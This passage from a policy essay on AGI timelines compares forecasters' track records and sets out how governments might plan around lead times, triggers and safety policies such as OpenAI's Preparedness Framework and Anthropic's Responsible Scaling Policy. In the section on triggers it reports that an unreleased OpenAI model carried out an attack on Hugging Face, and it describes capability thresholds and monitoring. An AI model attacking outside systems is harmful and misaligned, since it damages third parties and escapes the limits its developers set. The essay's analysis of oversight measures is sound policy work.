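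Later surveys don't fit the pattern either. If researchers always predicted that human-level AI was the same distance away, the expected wait would stay constant. In the AI Impacts surveys, it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The latest figure is inside the familiar range, but a habit of giving such figures doesn't alone explain why researchers' forecasts moved there as AI improved.

### Forecasts of test scores since 2021

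Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked soon after they are made. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best results on four tests by the following June. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a later survey, which asked about the end of 2025. The table shows the median forecasts and the results. The figures for SWE-bench Verified come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

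| Test | Deadline | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU, exam questions | June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | June 2022 | 73% | 75% |
| Classifying deliberately distorted pictures | June 2022 | 70% | 67% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | End of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | End of 2025 | 60% | 73% |
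| Cybench, computer security | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | End of 2025 | 88% | 81% |

Forecasters were too low more often than too high, and their largest error was a serious underestimate on MATH. The best score was about 7% when Steinhardt's contest opened. Forecasters expected it to double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. Respondents to the later survey came within a point on FrontierMath and overestimated AI's performance on software repairs. However, the table shows only medians, and a result above the median is not in itself an error, since that should happen half the time. Scoring these forecasts properly requires the probabilities each person assigned across the whole range of results.

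The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022, which asked superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no difference in accuracy between the groups. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse, about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

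But individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, such as disasters, that didn't occur, or about quantities that change slowly. The result may therefore reflect the choice of questions more than the forecasters' skill. It still suggests that AI forecasters should have to beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend before their forecasts are given much weight.

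### Todd's review of October 2026

From comparisons like these, Todd found that most groups had predicted slower progress than occurred, and company heads slightly faster. On FrontierMath, he forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the Institute's panel, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

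Some of his comparisons are better supported than others. His figure of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's. He reports a score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2025, when he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives a different score. He also says most people had expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. But Anthropic's Mythos model had passed only the public's median forecast in the Institute's spring survey, not the other groups' medians.

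Todd's explanation of his own errors makes the comparison less decisive than it looks. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend lasted, so forecasters who had doubted it were wrong on one test after another for the same reason. A dozen such misses are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones. They may show little more than that the optimists were right about one question, whether the faster trend would last.

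Whether a forecaster looks too slow also depends on which outcomes are scored. Forecasts of spectacular AI test scores have done very well. The optimists look worse on real research work, where Naam thinks popular forecasts overestimated AI. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. If the proof is right, his Brier score is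 0.86. If it is wrong, and no other solution appears in time, his score is 0.005. If mathematicians don't confirm the proof until 2029, his score depends on whether the question required the proof to be confirmed by the deadline or only to exist by then.

Another claimed proof may resolve the question first. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, in the computer-checkable language Lean. Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Zvi is a blogger, and his report doesn't replace a check by mathematicians that the Lean code states the right theorem. If either proof holds, the survey's median forecast for this question was nearly three decades too late.

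### Missed dates and unfair marks

Company heads have made several forecasts that missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. By September 2026, the site had settled five forecasts and marked four of them as missed.

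That 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site aims to record "the loudest public predictions", and bold forecasts attract more attention and fail more often. Some of its marks are also disputable. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, which allowed for the possibility that they would not. The mark for Amodei's forecast depends on whose code counts. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product was saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If so, the forecast was a few months late at Anthropic and much later elsewhere.

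The remaining miss is a 2016 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger marked him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is fair evidence against his advice about training, but it doesn't test his forecast of what the technology could do. To score that forecast, one would have to compare the best system of 2021 with radiologists on the same scans.

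The site lists only one success. It credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which a Google DeepMind system did. But Yudkowsky hadn't said that it would happen. He had a bet on it with the researcher Paul Christiano, in which he put the chance at "at least 16%" and Christiano put it at 8%. At those figures their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. Yudkowsky's forecast was still the better of the two, because he gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did.

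Todd's rule of thumb is that what company heads say will happen in six months has tended to happen in six to eighteen. If the same factor applied to longer forecasts, "within two years" would mean two to six years, but nobody knows whether it does. The delay might instead be a fixed few months, which would hardly matter to a forecast of AGI, or it might grow as forecasts become more ambitious. In January 2026, Amodei made another forecast that can be tested, saying that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027.

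### Forecasters who grade themselves

The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half, and 67% if they count as hits. Five of the ten predictions made in 2025 were partials, so the success rate for that year ranges from 20% to 70%. The team publishes its reasons for every grade and advises readers to be suspicious of the partials.

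The team gave no probabilities with its predictions, so no version of its success rate can show whether it was overconfident. Getting 33 out of 69 right would be almost perfect calibration if it had given each prediction a 50% chance, but poor calibration if it had given each 90%. The team reasonably says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because many of its predictions are about unusual events. It does better on products and company behaviour than on geopolitics or investment, though it has graded only four predictions on each of the last two.

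Many of its failed predictions were too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China within a year. That didn't happen, but chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. A forecaster who had given a probability for each year, instead of only a one-year deadline as the team did, could have earned some credit for the later controls.

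Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues had a harder task scoring *AI 2027*, because the date for its main event hadn't arrived. They estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, rather than counting hits and misses. In February 2026 they put the pace at about 65% of the story's for the things they could measure. At that rate, the twelve months in which the story's AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence would take about eighteen months, between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they revised the period to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

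The 65% depends on several choices. AI Futures Project graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. A plain average gives 75% and the median is 84%. The team averaged within categories first so that computing wouldn't dominate, which lowered the overall score. Progress on the time horizon was 66% of the pace shown in the graph the team originally published, but that graph contained an error. Measured against the model's actual central path, the pace was 104%.

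The mark for AI's contribution to research was low for a different reason. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the team had mostly changed its mind about how much AI was helping at the start. After such a change, the same progress can reasonably be scored in two ways. Suppose, as an invented example, that forecasters think AI makes researchers 20% faster and will make them 50% faster in a year. Later they decide that the true figures were 5% at the start and 25% after a year. AI's help has grown by 20 of the expected 30 points, or two thirds, if measured from the corrected 5%, but by only 5 points, or 17%, if measured from the original 20%.

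Others judged *AI 2027* as soon as Kokotajlo moved his own dates later. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 or at any time in President Trump's second term, and complained that American policy had rested on speculation. By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, after METR's investigation at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. On that one measure, progress had gone from behind the scenario's schedule to ahead of it in nine months. Progress may fall behind again, and readers can't score the main prediction until 2027 is over.

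The team's newer model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times below 4%. On the same evidence, it did badly if METR's central estimate is right, with a Brier score over 0.92 on this question, but the score is below 0.002 if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, because then the event didn't happen. Others were surprised too. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. No scoring rule can rank these forecasts while the estimate of the actual speed-up has such a wide range.

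An outside grader can reduce some of these problems by fixing the rules in advance. *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict. An "on track" rating is still a forecast, so the only one of the eight predictions with a settled verdict is the wrong one, that open-source models would fade.

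### More than ten years ahead

None of the recent track records covers a long period, but many AGI forecasts extend decades ahead. Some older long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy collected were close. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. Both quantities change slowly and had long records to extrapolate, but there is no comparable data for the arrival of AGI.

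Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which began in the 1980s, included questions that looked ten and 25 years ahead. When he published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their dates, so his often-quoted finding about the limits of expertise rests mostly on forecasts of up to five years. He and his colleagues reported on the longer forecasts in 2023. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some subjects, but it is hard to know in advance whether AGI is one of them.

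Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report shows that a long-range forecast can get much right and still give a doubtful date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with seeing in 2020 that growth in computing would drive AI progress, and finds that most of her assumptions have held up against her critics'. It also judges her date, in the early 2050s, to be about twenty years too late. Since AGI has not arrived, that verdict compares her forecast with what people now expect. If AGI arrives in 2052, her date will have been more accurate than the corrections to it.

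Simon and Minsky expected human-level machines far too soon, while forecasters since 2021 have mostly underestimated how fast test scores would rise. These errors are compatible because machines have repeatedly passed tests sooner than expected and then turned out to lack other abilities that people had assumed a passing machine would have. The recent underestimates are a reason to expect AGI earlier only to the extent that the tests now measure the abilities that matter.

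It is also uncertain whether the people who best forecast test scores will be the best at forecasting AGI. Kokotajlo argues that the habits of good forecasters look like general skills, since people who were accurate on one kind of political question tended to be accurate on others. But those questions were all resolved within about a year, while AGI forecasts all concern one event that hasn't happened yet.

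A good short-term record may not change the combined forecast much. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2032 and another gives 20%. Someone who trusts them equally would average these to 40%. If the first forecaster deserves twice as much weight on one-year questions, and all of that skill carries over to longer forecasts, the average becomes 47%. If the chance that the skill carries over is only 50%, the average becomes 43%.

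## Planning when the dates are disputed

A minister who has read all these track records may still not know whose dates to believe, but has to decide what to do anyway. Some actions make sense on every credible forecast, and the minister can find them without settling the dispute. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible actions.
2. Estimate the lead time of each one, which is how long it takes from decision to effect.
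3. Sort the actions by how much their value depends on when AGI arrives.
4. Start the ones that pay on every forecast.
5. Give each of the others a review date or a trigger. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a response or a review whatever the date.

For the first step, officials can borrow from existing lists. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a response from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes research into methods of verification, a fully verifiable data centre, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. The Institute thinks some preparation is justified even though nobody knows how much automation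 would speed up AI progress. An agreement to slow down is of little use until each side can check that the other is keeping it, so research on verification has to begin well before anyone needs the agreement.

### What would be ready in time

The table below compares five lead times with three forecasts. The early date, 1 October 2027, is the middle of the July–December range that most of Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations gave for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The middle date, 2035, is the midpoint of a 2030–2040 window. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published with the Centre for Future Generations, gives that window as plausible for AGI, "or potentially earlier". The late date, 2057, is the approximate median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The forecasts are about different events, but for each one a planner can ask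 whether an action would take effect first.

Two of the actions in the table are construction projects, assumed to start in January 2027. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024, inside an existing factory. Vogtle 3, a nuclear reactor in the American state of Georgia, took ten years and four months from first concrete in 2013 to commercial operation in 2023. Most projects fall between these extremes.

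The other three actions are laws. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's governor signed on 6 July 2026 the first American state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but its duties for "high-risk" systems start much later.

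| Action | Start | Takes effect | Lead time | Ready by October 2027? | By 2035? | By 2057? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, at Colossus's pace | January 2027 | May 2027 | 4 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois audits | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months | No, 3 months late | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties, stand-alone systems | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months | No, 2 months late | Yes | Yes |
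| EU duties, AI inside regulated products | August 2024 | August 2028 | 48 months | No, 10 months late | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear reactor, at Vogtle 3's pace | January 2027 | May 2037 | 124 months | No | No | Yes |

If the early forecast is right, only the data centre will be ready in time. According to the National Law Review, the EU duties for stand-alone systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit assessment, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. That was 14 months before the early date, but the postponement moved them to two months after it. The lead times for laws would also be longer if counted from the first proposal. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before those duties will apply.

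Sarma and colleagues write that the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 has "limited operational consequence". To them, the important signal is that informed estimates have moved decades closer. That view is reasonable for someone deciding whether to prepare at all, but the difference determines whether each of the three legal measures in the table will be in force when AGI arrives.

A planner with a full probability curve can also work out the chance that an action will be ready in time. For example, the invented forecaster described earlier gives a 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

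| Lead time | Chance of finishing before AGI if work starts in January 2027 | If it starts a year later | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 90% | 7 |
| 4 years | 68% | 58% | 10 |
| 10 years | 36% | 32.5% | 3.5 |

The points lost equal the probability that AGI arrives during the extra year of waiting. For the four-year action, that year is 2031, and the forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving then. Delay therefore loses the most points for actions that would finish around the time AGI is most likely to arrive, so the slowest action isn't always the most urgent. A planner would still have to weight these points by how much good each action does.

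### Which actions depend on the date

Better defences against cyberattacks are worth building whichever forecast is right, because existing AI systems can already attack computer networks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists actions of this kind under headings such as transparency and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They want the country to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, without trying to win the AGI race or slow it.

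People can disagree about what belongs in this group. One of Noahpinion's headings is extending America's lead over China, to allow more time to manage the risks. Someone who thinks racing is the main danger could regret that policy on any timeline.

Other actions depend heavily on the date. Strict safety requirements that take effect at once make most sense if AGI is near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues think governments can base job policies on visible changes in employment, wages and productivity, provided that they set up the necessary programmes first. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and administer, so a government can pass the law and set up the payment system now, and put off only the decision to start paying.

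Sarma and colleagues put support for research, computing infrastructure and training in a third group, which should continue steadily regardless of the latest forecast. Research programmes take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them whenever the forecast changes is expensive. The right size for these programmes, however, may well depend on the date.

### Triggers instead of dates

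Government officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree on what to do if a particular milestone is reached. Sarma and colleagues suggest two of the milestones described earlier as triggers for reassessing long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The second trigger would be hard to measure. By OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, described earlier, AI was already doing about three quarters of the company's research work in August 2026, but counting research decisions would give a much lower share. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on an expert workshop, describes some observers who take AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The two groups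 would probably also disagree about whether the trigger had fired.

AI companies have the most experience with triggers, because their safety policies tie precautions to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

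This trigger fired in the summer of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra was Critical, and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place (first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and extended its monitoring of the model's actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company began to act 25 days before it was sure, which is a sensible way to use a trigger when measurement is slow.

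But the trigger didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model carried it out. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has designated Critical, so the model behind the attack had not triggered the strictest rule. The attack was also one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down that summer, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the delays.

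Triggers may also fire too late for slow actions. Suppose an action takes 18 months, and officials need three months to measure the condition and three more to decide. The trigger then has to fire at least two years before AGI. If AI starts completing multi-week projects only a year before AGI, a government that waited for that sign would finish a year after AGI arrived, even if the sign was the right one. It could choose an earlier sign and accept more false alarms, or do the slow parts in advance.

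### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that passed certain capability levels, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't introduce them. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. When Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February 2026, it explained that the levels had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It then supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

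The policy pushed Anthropic to build better filters against misuse, which it switched on in May 2025 as a precaution. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but this mostly didn't happen.

The new policy dropped the implied pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the pledge was always weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor didn't have equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, which could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

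The company also replaced its threshold for AI research, which had been a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy dropped the threshold and kept a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, described earlier, implies a factor of between 1.24 and 2.6. METR used a different baseline period, but even without that difference the range would be too wide to show whether the pace of progress has doubled.

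Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think honesty about what a company will do is better than a pledge it won't keep, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. They also report that some people now trust the company's commitments less. In April Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause. A government that had counted on the old pledge would need a new plan, so a voluntary trigger is a poor choice as the only safeguard against a serious risk.

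Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. They prefer indicators that prompt officials to reassess. This avoids a foolish automatic response, but officials can easily reassess and do nothing. One remedy is to require named officials to publish a decision within, say, 30 days of an indicator passing its threshold, even if they decide to change nothing.

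### Combining a trigger with a final date

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties to the availability of compliance support, because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, duties for stand-alone systems would begin six months after the Commission decided that adequate support existed, and duties for certain product-related systems would begin twelve months after. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would still begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

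The EU's member governments and Parliament both preferred fixed dates (Niestadt, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament wanted predictability and legal certainty (SCL, *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes*, 2026), and its committees rejected the trigger by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (PPC Land, *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*). A company that needs a year to comply has good reason to dislike a rule that might give it only six months' notice.

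Fixing the dates gave certainty but ruled out an earlier start, since the fixed dates are the latest that the Commission's proposal allowed. Under that proposal, if the Commission had decided in January 2027 that companies had enough support, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun in July 2027, before the early forecast date instead of after it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines a date with a trigger in another way. In the state senate's version of the bill, a company's audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both figures are much easier to check than whether a model could help to make a weapon, but they are cruder,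 since a dangerous model could come from a smaller company.

### Acting too soon and acting too late

Some people who accept that the dates are uncertain conclude that governments should plan for the early ones. They argue that being unready for AGI could be disastrous, while preparing twenty years too soon would waste only some money. Suppose preparing costs 5 units and being unready does 100 units of damage. If preparing would prevent all the damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 5%.

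Sarma and colleagues present the opposing argument that a figure like 5 leaves out most of the cost. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can. Badly designed rules may also obstruct open-source developers and people who use AI for defence, and nobody can count the research that a rule discouraged. If these costs raise the 5 to 30, the preparation is worthwhile only when the chance of needing it is above 30%. The invented forecaster's 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would be just above that threshold. More work on dates won't settle a disagreement about these costs.

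Rules written early may also not suit later technology. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. Less than three years later they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. The company had left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it couldn't say what safeguards would suit models several generations away. The EU set a legal deadline for high-risk systems before the standards were ready, and then had to move the deadline.

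But waiting for better information leaves less time to prepare. Negele and colleagues want an official European report on preparing for AGI to be completed within about six months, so that governments have as long as possible to carry out its recommendations.

The two sides agree more about building capacity than about binding rules. If a government hires and trains people to test AI systems and AGI turns out to be thirty years away, those people can still test the systems of 2030. Passing a detailed rule too early, for systems nobody has seen, is more likely to do harm. But officials can draft such a rule and try it out in exercises years before a parliament has to vote on it, which shortens the lead time at little cost.

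### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AGI may affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Moore's law is a clear example of a forecast that influenced its own outcome. It began as an observation, but the semiconductor industry turned it into a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The industry's published roadmaps used it as a baseline, so chip makers, investors and governments could plan for the same improvements at the same time. Safety researchers and regulators could use a shared AI forecast in a similar way.

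Agreeing on an early date could also start a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought the first country to have it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. If companies reason the same way, each may test less because it expects its rivals to finish soon, and this may bring the date closer.

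An early forecast can also prevent itself from coming true. If a prediction of AGI in 2027 frightens governments into restricting AI research, AGI may not arrive that year, and a careless scorer would mark the forecaster wrong. Lifland and colleagues guarded against this by making their 2027 forecast conditional on companies not deliberately slowing down. Forecasters could also give two dates, one with a slowdown and one without, to show officials how much time a slowdown might gain.

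Critics suspect that some forecasters choose dates mainly for their effects. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. On this view, companies present AGI as near enough to need investment and light regulation now, yet too distant for anyone to hold them to it. This is a better reason to ask a company head for a probability and a definition than to dismiss early dates altogether. The paper also notes that in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The funding cycles of the 2020s can't explain that estimate.

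Publishing a date also puts credibility at risk. Suppose an official wins money for cyber defences by telling parliament that AGI will arrive in 2027. If it doesn't, parliament may cancel the defences in 2028, even though they were worth having against the AI systems of 2026. The official would have done better to justify the spending by the threat from those systems, and to use the forecast only to argue for acting quickly.

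### Changing a date in public

Deadlines are postponed for good and bad reasons, and outsiders can tell which only if they know what changed. The EU postponed its deadline for high-risk AI systems through a new law with new dates, and the Commission said the problem was late standards. But the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money sooner than they needed to, while those that had waited gained 16 months. Some may now expect the December 2027 deadline to be postponed too.

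Regular revisions avoid some of this trouble, because nobody has to treat each one as an admission of failure. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter, and it explains why they changed. The public change log in Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists five versions between February and July 2026. The log lets readers see when the company changed a commitment and compare the wording, though it doesn't make a weaker commitment stronger.

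A useful revision includes the old and new probabilities, the reason for the change (new evidence, a new definition or only the passage of time), and the actions it affects. Suppose that in June 2027 a ministry raises its chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 32% to 45%, because AI systems have begun to complete month-long research projects. A four-year programme that began in January 2027 now has a 55% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, down from 68%, so the ministry looks for parts of it that could be ready in two years. Its work on cyber defences continues unchanged. It also keeps the original 32% on its website, so that anyone can score both forecasts when 2030 ends.
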